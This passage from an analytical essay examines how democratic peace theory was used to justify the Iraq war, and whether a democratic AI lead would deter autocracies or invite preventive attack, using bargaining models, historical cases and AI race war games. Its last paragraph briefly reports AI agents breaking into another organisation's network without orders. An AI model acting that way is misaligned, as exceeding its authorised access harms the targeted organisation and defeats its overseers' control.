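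This claim was about terrorism, which democratic peace theory doesn't cover. It was also doubtful, since the Red Army Faction, a left-wing terrorist group, emerged in West Germany while the country was a stable democracy.

By November 2003, the argument about peace had become central to the case for the war. In *Remarks on the 20th Anniversary of the National Endowment for Democracy* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 2003), Bush announced a "forward strategy of freedom in the Middle East" and said that "the advance of freedom leads to peace". He noted that the number of democracies had grown from about 40 in the early 1970s to about 120 at the end of the century, and said it was "no accident" that this happened while the most influential country was a democracy. He also rejected the idea that a country must be ready for democracy before it starts, arguing that practising democracy makes it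 ready, which is nearly the opposite of what Mansfield and Snyder advise.

Bush stated the finding itself on 12 November 2004, at a news conference with the British prime minister, Tony Blair (Public Papers of the Presidents, *The President's News Conference With Prime Minister Tony Blair*, 2004). A reporter asked whether he could live with a Palestinian or Iraqi leader who was peaceful but not a democrat. Bush replied that "democracies don't go to war with each other", and explained that people in most societies dislike war and understand what it means. That is roughly Kant's argument. It doesn't explain why democracies would avoid war only with each other, because people who dislike war should also dislike wars against autocracies, and the war Bush was fighting in Iraq had begun as one.

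Condoleezza Rice (2005), Bush's secretary of state, made the strongest version of the argument in *The Promise of Democratic Peace*, where she wrote that democracy is "the only assurance of lasting peace and security between states". She added that the character of governments now mattered more than the distribution of power between them, the reverse of Waltz's view. She also wrote that democracy "by its very nature is never imposed", though more than 100,000 American troops were in Iraq at the time. Five days later Susan Rice (2005), an unrelated former Clinton official, replied in *Beyond Democratic Peace* that democracy in the Middle East was desirable and "maybe necessary but hardly sufficient" for American security.

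### How much the premise mattered

Most of the evidence suggests that the United States did not invade Iraq to extend the democratic peace. In the February 2003 speech, Bush said he hoped Iraq would "disarm, fully and peacefully", and threatened force if it didn't. Taken literally, this meant that Saddam could have avoided war by disarming, even if he remained a dictator. VOA's *Bush Outlines Vision of Post-Saddam Hussein Iraq* (2003) reported that one aim of the speech was to win Muslim support for military action to disarm Iraq.

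Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary and one of the war's strongest supporters, told *Vanity Fair* in May 2003 that officials had settled on weapons of mass destruction as the core reason because everyone could agree on it. He thought that Saddam's treatment of the Iraqi people was a reason to help them, but not enough by itself to risk American lives on that scale. In November 2004, Blair treated democracy as the plan for after the war rather than the reason for it, saying that the allies didn't want another dictator to replace Saddam.

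The timing fits too. In October 2003 the American team searching Iraq told Congress that it had found no stocks of banned weapons, and Bush gave his "forward strategy" speech a month later. About five weeks before the news conference with Blair, the team released its final report, concluding that Iraq had no such stocks when the war began.

There is some evidence on the other side. A 1998 law made it American policy to support the removal of Saddam's regime and the emergence of a democratic government, and Congress cited that law in its 2002 resolution authorising the war. Owen grants that the real motives may have been complex, but says that replacing Saddam with a democracy was "central to Washington's rhetoric" by the time the bombing began. In December 2005, Bush said the goal had always been more than removing a dictator (White House, 2005). His statement is weak evidence, since by then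 he needed a reason to keep fighting.

The war most likely could have happened without the peace argument but not without the weapons claim. Congress would probably not have authorised an invasion just to make Iraq democratic. The peace argument made the war look more worthwhile beforehand, and after the invasion it became a main reason to stay in Iraq.

### What the theorists said

Russett, who had done much to establish the finding, was angry. In December 2004 he wrote in the Catholic magazine *Commonweal* that some of the theory's developers felt "our creation has been perverted", and he compared them to the scientists who built the atomic bomb to defeat Hitler and then saw it dropped on Japan. In *Bushwhacking the Democratic Peace* (Russett 2005), he argued that the administration had used the theory to justify the war after the fact.

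Russett said he and his colleagues had always opposed the policy of "fight them, beat them, and make them democratic", and he had given a similar warning in his 1993 book. He accepted that a country may have to impose a democratic government on an attacker it has defeated, and thought the invasion of Afghanistan was such a case. But he rejected Bush's comparison of Iraq with Germany and Japan. The Allies had fought those countries in response to attacks, and most Germans and Japanese no longer saw their old governments as legitimate. Iraq was poor after years of war and sanctions, depended on oil and had deep ethnic and religious divisions. All of its neighbours except Turkey were dictatorships.

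Owen was more sympathetic to Bush. He called the wish to change the authoritarian status quo in the Middle East admirable, and he asked whether professors were refusing to take responsibility for the consequences of their own ideas. But he thought the White House had got the science wrong, because the claim that democracies don't fight each other has no practical implications by itself. To justify the invasion, Bush also had to assume that America could turn Iraq into a democracy without sacrificing too much, and scholars had no agreed account of how countries become democratic.

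In *Democratic Peace: A Political Biography* (2013), the Israeli political scientist Piki Ish-Shalom describes how the theory changed as it entered politics. Scholars construct a theory, the public comes to treat a simplified form of it as common knowledge, and politicians adopt that form as a conviction. The change from Doyle's cautious first version to Clinton's unqualified one fits this account well. By 2005, Condoleezza Rice was calling democracy the only assurance of peace.

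Unlike Russett, Ish-Shalom thinks scholars share some responsibility for how politicians use their theories. This seems fair to those who told governments to promote democracy without saying how, but less fair to Russett, who had warned against exactly this use.

Bush also drew ideas from outside political science. He publicly recommended *The Case for Democracy* (2004) by the Israeli politician and former Soviet dissident Natan Sharansky, who argued that dictators need foreign enemies to keep control at home. This argument is monadic, meaning that it gives a reason to expect any free society to be peaceful, whether or not its neighbours are free.

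### Where the argument broke, and the AI version

Bush's argument, reconstructed from the speeches of 2003, had six steps:

1. Iraq's government threatens the United States with its weapons and its ties to terrorists.
2. American forces can remove that government.
3. Iraq can then become a stable democracy at an acceptable cost.
4. A democratic Iraq will be peaceful and will not produce terrorists.
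5. Its example will help democracy to spread through the region.
6. Therefore, the invasion will make the region and the United States safer.

American forces took Baghdad in about three weeks, so Bush was right that they could remove the government. Most of the rest went wrong.

The strength of the democratic peace finding made little difference to the case for invasion, because the plan also required Iraq to become a stable democracy and its neighbours to follow. Suppose Iraq had a 20 per cent chance of becoming a stable democracy at an acceptable cost, its neighbours then had a 30 per cent chance of following, and the new democracies had a 95 per cent chance of staying at peace with each other. The plan would have had a 5.7 per cent chance of working (0.2 × 0.3 × 0.95). If democracies were certain to stay at peace, the chance would have been 6 per cent.

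The weapons of mass destruction used to justify the invasion didn't exist, and voters couldn't check the secret intelligence behind the claim. The argument for a democratic AI lead has a similar weakness, because many of the forecasts about powerful AI come from companies that would profit from the policy. But outsiders can test the published models, and the evidence of Chinese surveillance in Xinjiang doesn't depend on secret sources. Unlike the invasion, chip controls can also be reversed if the forecasts turn out to be wrong.

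Iraqis voted in 2005, but a civil war followed, and the fighting after the invasion killed more than 100,000 civilians. This fits the broader evidence that imposed regime change rarely produces democracy in countries like Iraq. Mansfield and Snyder's *Prone to Violence* (2005) treated the violence as a fundamental problem with Bush's strategy, not merely a "speed bump". They feared in particular that a half-democratic Iraq would attack its neighbours, but this has not happened.

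Amodei's hope that AI will bring down dictators also leaves open how a weakened autocracy would become a democracy. He can defend the rest of his plan without explaining this, because deterrence would work even if China stayed autocratic. Bush couldn't rely on deterrence after the invasion because he had removed the government he would have deterred.

Even a fully democratic Iraq would have had only one democracy among its six neighbours. Under the invented rates used earlier for autocratic, mixed and democratic pairs, becoming democratic would have raised Iraq's total risk of war with them from 7 to 10.1. Elections did not stop terrorism either, and the Islamic State grew out of the insurgency that followed the invasion. Bush applied a finding about pairs of democracies to autocratic neighbours and terrorist groups. Supporters of a democratic AI lead make a similar mistake if they use the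 finding to argue that the United States would leave China alone.

Condoleezza Rice's article listed encouraging signs for democracy in Lebanon, Egypt, Kuwait and the Palestinian territories. The month it was published, an Egyptian court jailed the runner-up in the presidential election. In January 2006 Hamas, which the United States considered a terrorist group, won the Palestinian election. In *George Bush's Speech at the 20th Anniversary*, Twining defends Bush's argument by pointing to the peaceful collapse of the Soviet Union and the spread of democracy in eastern Europe. Eastern Europe is a good example of how democracy can spread, but it happened there without an invasion.

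The AI argument is stronger on this point. Countries would join Amodei's coalition because they wanted chips and protection, much as Hungary and Romania wanted to join NATO and the European Union. Russett also thought that UN peacekeeping and regional organisations had a better record than invasions, especially organisations made up mostly of democracies. A coalition that required free elections might be one of these organisations, but Amodei's has no such requirement.

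Bush's November 2003 speech is uncomfortably similar to Amodei's 2024 essay. Bush credited American leadership with the growth of democracy and said historians would marvel at how technology had frustrated censorship. But the United States was also the leading democracy in the 1960s and early 1970s, when Brazil, Greece and Chile came under military rule, so its leadership alone can't explain that growth.

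### What Iraq suggests about restraint

The invasion of Iraq is most relevant to the premise that democracies with a clear lead will not use it to start wars. In its September 2002 strategy, the Bush administration called America's military strength unparalleled and said "we do not use our strength to press for unilateral advantage". The same month Rice, then national security adviser, argued that enough American strength could "dissuade military competition", according to The Globalist's *U.S. National Security*. Supporters of a democratic lead in AI make much the same promise. The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003 without the explicit approval of the UN Security Council.

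The usual democratic restraints were all present. Congress debated the war and authorised it by 77 votes to 23 in the Senate and 296 to 133 in the House. Newspapers were free to question the intelligence, and most Americans supported the invasion when it began. Amodei's coalition might rely on its members to restrain each other, but France and Germany, both American allies, opposed the war and couldn't stop it. The war shows that a democracy may attack a much weaker country when it thinks its cause is just. That would be true even if, as Bush's defenders can argue, the war was justified because Saddam had invaded two neighbours and defied UN resolutions for 12 years.

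The comparison is limited because no supporter of a democratic AI lead proposes to invade anyone, and China has nuclear weapons, which Iraq didn't. Countries would join Amodei's coalition voluntarily, whereas Iraqis had no say in the invasion. But China would not have agreed to lose access to chips, or to have democratic intelligence services undermine its government from within.

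## Would an autocracy attack to stop a democracy's AI lead?

Supporters of a democratic lead in AI expect it to deter autocracies, but it can do so only once it exists. While a democracy is still pulling ahead, an autocracy that expects to fall far behind may have a reason to attack before its chances of winning get worse. This would be a preventive war, as opposed to a pre-emptive war, which a state starts because it thinks the enemy is about to strike.

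Researchers who study preventive war mostly ask how fast power is shifting, how much a war would cost, and whether the weaker side can trust the stronger one later. Democracy matters to them only if it affects one of these factors.

### Why states fight when both would prefer peace

War destroys lives and wealth, so two states that agree on who would probably win should both do better by dividing what they are disputing in line with the expected outcome. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon explains why states sometimes fail to reach such a deal.

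One reason an autocracy might attack is a commitment problem. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that the rising state would like to promise not to exploit the declining one later, and the declining state would like to accept. But both know the promise would be worthless once the rising state was dominant. In Fearon's version, neither side misunderstands the other's aims, so better communication would not help.

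A simple model shows when this leads to war. Each year, two states divide something worth 1. If they fight, the winner keeps all of it from then on. The declining state wins with probability p1 if it fights this year and with a lower probability, p2, if it fights later. War reduces the declining state's payoff by cA every year from then on, and the rising state's by cB. The discount factor d is the value today of 1 unit next year, so 1 unit every year forever is worth 1/(1 − d).

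1. Attacking now is worth (p1 − cA)/(1 − d) to the declining state.
2. If it waits, the most the rising state can give it this year is everything, which is worth 1.
3. From next year the rising state could expect 1 − p2 − cB a year from fighting, so it won't settle for less. That leaves the declining state at most p2 + cB a year, worth d(p2 + cB)/(1 − d) today.
4. The declining state attacks if the first amount is larger than the other two combined.

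Rearranging gives the condition for war:

d(p1 − p2) > (1 − d)(1 − p1) + cA + d·cB

Bargaining fails when the declining state's gain from fighting before the balance shifts exceeds the most it could gain from a generous settlement this year plus the costs of war to both sides. Powell (2006) showed that the same mechanism explains some coups and civil wars. In each case, power shifts in one period by more than the two sides would save by not fighting.

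Suppose d is 0.9 and the declining state's chance of winning will drop from 50 per cent this year to 10 per cent next year. The left side is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1 a year, the right side is 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.24. The left side is larger, so the declining state attacks, since attacking is worth 4 to it and waiting is worth at most 2.8.

A permanent equal split would be worth 5 to each side, more than the 4 each expects from war. But next year the rising state could expect 0.8 a year from fighting, so it would have no reason to keep to the equal split.

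If war costs each side 0.3 a year instead, the right side is 0.05 + 0.3 + 0.27 = 0.62 and peace holds. The outcome switches from war to peace when the cost reaches about 0.16 each. A war between the United States and China could cost both far more than that because both have nuclear weapons. This is the best reason to expect peace.

However, peace in the second example depends partly on the harm that the declining state could still do later. If AI let the rising state fight next year at no cost, the right side would fall to 0.35 and the declining state would attack. A government that shared Amodei's doubts about nuclear deterrence would have much more to fear from waiting. It would still hesitate to attack if it expected nuclear retaliation today, because an attack is worth nothing to it at a cost of 0.5 a year.

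AI might also create the conditions for a pre-emptive war. Fearon compares this situation to that of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose each of two states wins 65 per cent of the time if it strikes first and 35 per cent if it strikes second, and each loses the equivalent of 10 per cent of what is in dispute by fighting. Each will keep to a deal only if it gets more than 55 per cent, so no division satisfies both. If AI makes surprise cyberattacks much more effective than defences, the United States and China could end up in this position even without a long-term shift in power.

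### Whether it helps that the stronger side is a democracy

The condition for war has no term for a state's type of government. The rising state's regime matters only if it changes what the declining state can expect next year, most obviously by making the rising state's promises believable.

The promises needn't be perfectly believable. In the first example, suppose the rising state promises to keep giving up half the yearly total, and the declining state expects only 0.2 a year if the promise fails. The declining state will prefer peace as long as it thinks the promise has at least a 44 per cent chance of lasting.

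Research on whether democracies keep their promises is mixed. Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel found in 2009 that autocracies became more likely to break their alliances when a leader with different supporters took over, whereas this made much less difference in democracies. But Erik Gartzke and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch found in 2004 that democracies were less likely than other states to come to their allies' aid in war. Downes and Sechser found that democracies' threats are no more successful than those of other states, which also counts against the idea that democracies are more credible.

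These studies are about promises to allies and threats to enemies. An autocracy falling behind in AI would need to believe a different kind of promise, that a democracy won't exploit a weaker adversary. The history of such promises is discouraging. In the 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie, the United States promised the Black Hills to the Lakota. Prospectors found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the land in 1877. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of compensation, which is a point in favour of democratic courts, but the Lakota didn't get the land back.

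More recent promises have fared little better. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for sanctions relief, and Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018 although inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi eight years later. Autocracies break such promises too, as Russia did with its 1994 promise to respect Ukraine's borders. But the Chinese government would be judging an American promise, and this record gives it little reason to expect that promise to outlast a change of president.

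Democracy could also help by making it easier to see what a country is doing. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro point out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from decisions to build weapons, not from ordinary economic growth. If rivals can see the build-up, the threat of attack deters it and peace holds. If a state can build in secret, its rivals may attack on suspicion, even when it isn't building anything. Their example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

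With the numbers above, a little suspicion might be enough to prompt an attack. Suppose the two sides now split the yearly total equally, which is worth 5 to each if nothing changes. If the rival is secretly building a weapon that will cut the other side's chance of winning to 10 per cent, the other side gets half this year and 0.2 a year afterwards, worth 2.3 in total. Attacking is worth 4, so the other side does better by attacking once it puts the chance of a secret build-up above 37 per cent.

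Journalists and legislators in a democracy might reveal such a build-up, so foreign governments might be less likely to suspect one. But for AI, the important information is what the best unreleased models can do, and American companies guard this closely. A race would probably make them more secretive.

### How often declining states attack

The political scientist Graham Allison counts 16 cases in the past 500 years in which a rising power challenged a ruling one, and war followed in 12. This count overstates the danger from declining states, because the challenger sometimes attacked first, as Japan did against Russia in 1904. Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent studied 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power suffered a sharp relative decline. In 11 to 15 of them, the declining power responded by cutting back its commitments.

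Those declines usually took years or decades, so they aren't much like the sudden shift that some people expect from AI. The American nuclear monopoly is a closer comparison. The Soviet Union did not attack the United States to end it, even though Stalin could expect that American bombers would be able to destroy Soviet cities. His country was recovering from a devastating war, his army threatened Western Europe, and he expected to have his own bomb before long. An autocracy that thought it could catch up in AI might also wait.

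Japan in 1941 is the most worrying case. The United States cut off its oil that summer after Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina, and Congress had already funded a navy that Japan could not match. Japanese leaders expected their position to worsen and attacked in December. Monteiro and Debs (2018) note in *An Economic Theory of War* that the standard models predict rising states will keep the peace so they can keep growing, yet Germany and Japan were weak, rising states when they went to war. One possible explanation for Japan's choice is that its growth depended on imports that a stronger country could stop.

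Like the oil embargo on Japan, American chip controls deny a rival something it needs to keep up. But China can make some of its own chips, and its army could still move without American ones. Japan had also been conquering its neighbours for years before the embargo.

Randall Schweller argued in 1992 that only non-democracies wage preventive wars against rising rivals. In his account, declining democracies seek allies against a rising autocracy and make concessions to a rising democracy. If he is right, a democratic lead in AI would, on this point alone, be more dangerous than a Chinese lead, because the declining state would be an autocracy, the kind of state that wages preventive wars. If China led, the declining state would be the United States, which Schweller would expect to look for allies.

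Jack Levy argued in 2008 that democracies do fight preventive wars, citing American policy towards Iraq among other cases. He and Joseph Gochal had earlier studied Israel's 1956 attack on Egypt, which Israel launched partly because Egypt was about to receive large quantities of Soviet-bloc weapons. Levy's cases make it hard to maintain that democracies never fight preventive wars, but they don't show that democracies fight them as often as autocracies do.

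### Strikes on nuclear programmes

Democracies have also attacked to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor near Baghdad. Israel said Iraq would use the reactor to make bombs, while Iraq said it was for peaceful research. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, using Iraqi sources, later concluded that the strike led Saddam Hussein to begin a more determined secret weapons programme.

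Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar before a ceasefire on 24 June. It then suspended cooperation with UN inspectors, so other governments knew less about its enriched uranium. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear programme or seriously considered doing so. States were more likely to do either if they had already fought the target, if their interests differed widely from the target's, or if the target was highly autocratic. Democracies are therefore probably somewhat safer from attack, because other governments are less alarmed when a democracy builds something dangerous. But the governments that are less alarmed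 may be mostly other democracies.

The clearest cases of preventive attack all involved targets without nuclear weapons. Governments have been more cautious when the target might retaliate with nuclear weapons. American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, and Soviet officials considered it in 1969, when China already had a small arsenal. Neither country attacked. China would take a much greater risk by attacking the United States.

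### Would anyone attack an AI project?

The best-known version of the warning, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), is aimed at people who want America to race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence will give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that if both assumptions are true, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival and might attack it, hoping that a limited strike would lead only to a limited war.

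Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid an attack only if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence would do, if it kept the project secret, or if its rivals thought they could win the race themselves. The first contradicts the assumption that rivals do understand, and a project that large would be hard to hide. The third is possible only in a close race, so a clear democratic lead would rule it out. They add that China and Russia can read Amodei's hopes for "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991."

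Amodei's comparison of Marines with medieval swordsmen implies the kind of shift in power that makes preventive war attractive. The strongest case that an AI lead would deter autocracies is therefore also the strongest case for expecting an attack before the lead takes effect. A critic can avoid this conclusion by denying that AI will be so powerful, but then it is harder to explain why a lead would deter anyone.

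The weaker side might turn to sabotage, a less drastic step than starting a war. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to respond to a rival's bid for AI dominance with sabotage ranging from covert cyber operations to physical attacks on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think the leading AI powers are already in this position, and that it could keep the peace because no state would try for a monopoly if it expected the attempt to fail.

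Sabotage is tempting because the attacker doesn't have to win a war. In the first example, an equal split is worth 5 to the declining state, and waiting while power shifts is worth at most 2.8. If sabotage had an even chance of preserving the equal split, it would be worth trying as long as the expected loss from retaliation was less than 1.1. This calculation leaves out the chance that the rival rebuilds and the saboteur has to try again.

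If Hendrycks and his co-authors are right, a democratic lead large enough to dominate autocracies would never form, because rivals would stop it first. Their plan is for each side to prevent the other's monopoly, whereas Amodei's is for democracies to have one. Because the arrangement could fail by accident, they recommend that governments say clearly how they would escalate, place data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside.

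Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take the danger of war seriously but give several reasons to doubt that a state would attack. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless. They cite other sceptics, including Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash at RAND, and Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney in a 2025 essay on mutual sabotage. Fearon has argued that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. If so, the shift in power might be too small for his own model to predict war.

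On the other side, Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to superintelligence and also concludes that the risk of war is significant. The argument that leaders will dismiss the idea of superintelligence is weaker now that the United States has put the word in the name of its talks with China.

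The sceptics seem right that China is unlikely to deliberately attack American data centres while both countries can retaliate with nuclear weapons. A war over Taiwan is more plausible, because its chip factories could give China another reason to seize an island it already claims.

### War games

People who role-play an AI race often do attack. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, played between 2020 and 2024, in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and AI companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from reaching what the researchers call radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Players used nuclear weapons in a few games. In about a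 third of the more recent ones, China invaded Taiwan for its chip factories.

Agreements did not help as much as the players hoped. Few games produced a deal to slow AI development or pursue it jointly. When one did, the facilitators secretly asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one important team cheated. American elections also often ended the trust built in earlier turns when a Republican president replaced a Democratic one.

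This is weak evidence about real governments. The players were mostly American and European, even when they played China, and no one dies when a player starts a war. The designers wanted to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, made AI progress faster than they expected it to be in reality, and let dice settle many outcomes. The findings are the impressions of three facilitators, who also helped report them. But the players' reasoning is still informative, because people with no real hatred of the other side attacked when they thought they were about to lose everything.

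The games also show that a losing side turns to theft before it attacks. Theft of AI models or research secrets was one of the most common events across all the games. A state that can catch up by stealing has less need for war. The better protection against model theft that Amodei wants would therefore take away China's easiest way to avoid being left behind.

### What would make an attack less likely

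The table changes the first example one step at a time, on the assumption that the rising state gives the declining one as much as it credibly can.

| Change to the first example | Value of attacking | Value of waiting | Does the declining state attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 2.8 | Yes |
| War costs each side 0.3 a year | 2.0 | 4.6 | No |
| Its chance of winning falls only to 30 per cent | 4.0 | 4.6 | No |
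| Its chance falls to 10 per cent over four years | 4.0 | 4.75 | No |
| The rising state can bind itself to leave it half | 4.0 | 5.5 | No |

**A slower lead** gives the rising state more years to make concessions that could prevent an attack. But the 4.75 in the table assumes it hands over everything for four years. If it hands over half, waiting is worth only 3.0 to the declining state, which then attacks. Amodei's call to pace AI development would therefore make war less likely, but probably not by much unless the United States also offered China a great deal in the meantime.

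**A smaller lead** is a more reliable remedy. Waiting would still be worth 4.1 if the two sides split this year's total equally. But a close race has its own dangers. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, models such a race and finds that the temptation to sprint is greatest when the two sides are nearly level. The model assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and that pausing carries none. A smaller prize makes a pause easier to agree on, so the best combination may be a close race for a smaller prize.

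**Sharing AI's benefits** could lower the stakes of the race, but that depends on what the leader shares. Medicines and cheap energy would make China richer without changing who would win a war, and the United States could stop supplying them once it was dominant. Sharing chips or models would change the balance of power. Chadefaux (2011) showed in *Bargaining over power* that shifts in power never lead to war when both sides are fully informed and can negotiate over the sources of power. States negotiate in this way when they create demilitarised zones or give up weapons programmes. For AI, this would mean agreeing to limit computing power, whereas Amodei's plan to deny China chips would do little to reassure it.

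The remedy that Gruetzemacher and colleagues emphasise most is an agreement that guarantees the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic states, which they came to see as critical to success. They also say they became more willing to accept a Chinese victory that left Western countries free, because it would be far better than a catastrophe. But they recognise the commitment problem, which is that a winner could break its word. Preventing this might mean building the guarantee into the AI systems and letting rivals check that it was there, which would require cooperation on some of the most secret technology either country has. A guarantee would also rule out using AI to spread democracy to China.

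**Verification** would let states check each other's actions instead of relying on promises. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about it because they think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, as in past arms control successes. That looks doubtful now that companies use the same general models to serve customers and to speed up their own research. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms would eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would be much harder to monitor.

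Sharing research on how to keep AI under control is easier, because no government gains if its rival loses control. Rendall and colleagues compare it to the American decision during the Cold War to tell the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing this research would signal good intentions and reduce the risk of an accident, but it wouldn't stop one side from becoming much stronger.

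The United States and China have begun to talk about AI. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Trump met Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*.

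An incident channel could prevent a mistake from starting a war. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese network without orders, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Washington could quickly explain that it hadn't planned an attack. The channel would help less with the commitment problem, which can cause war even between governments that understand each other perfectly. To address that problem, the two countries would need limits that each could check the other was keeping, and the announcements did not include any. The next exchange is due by November.
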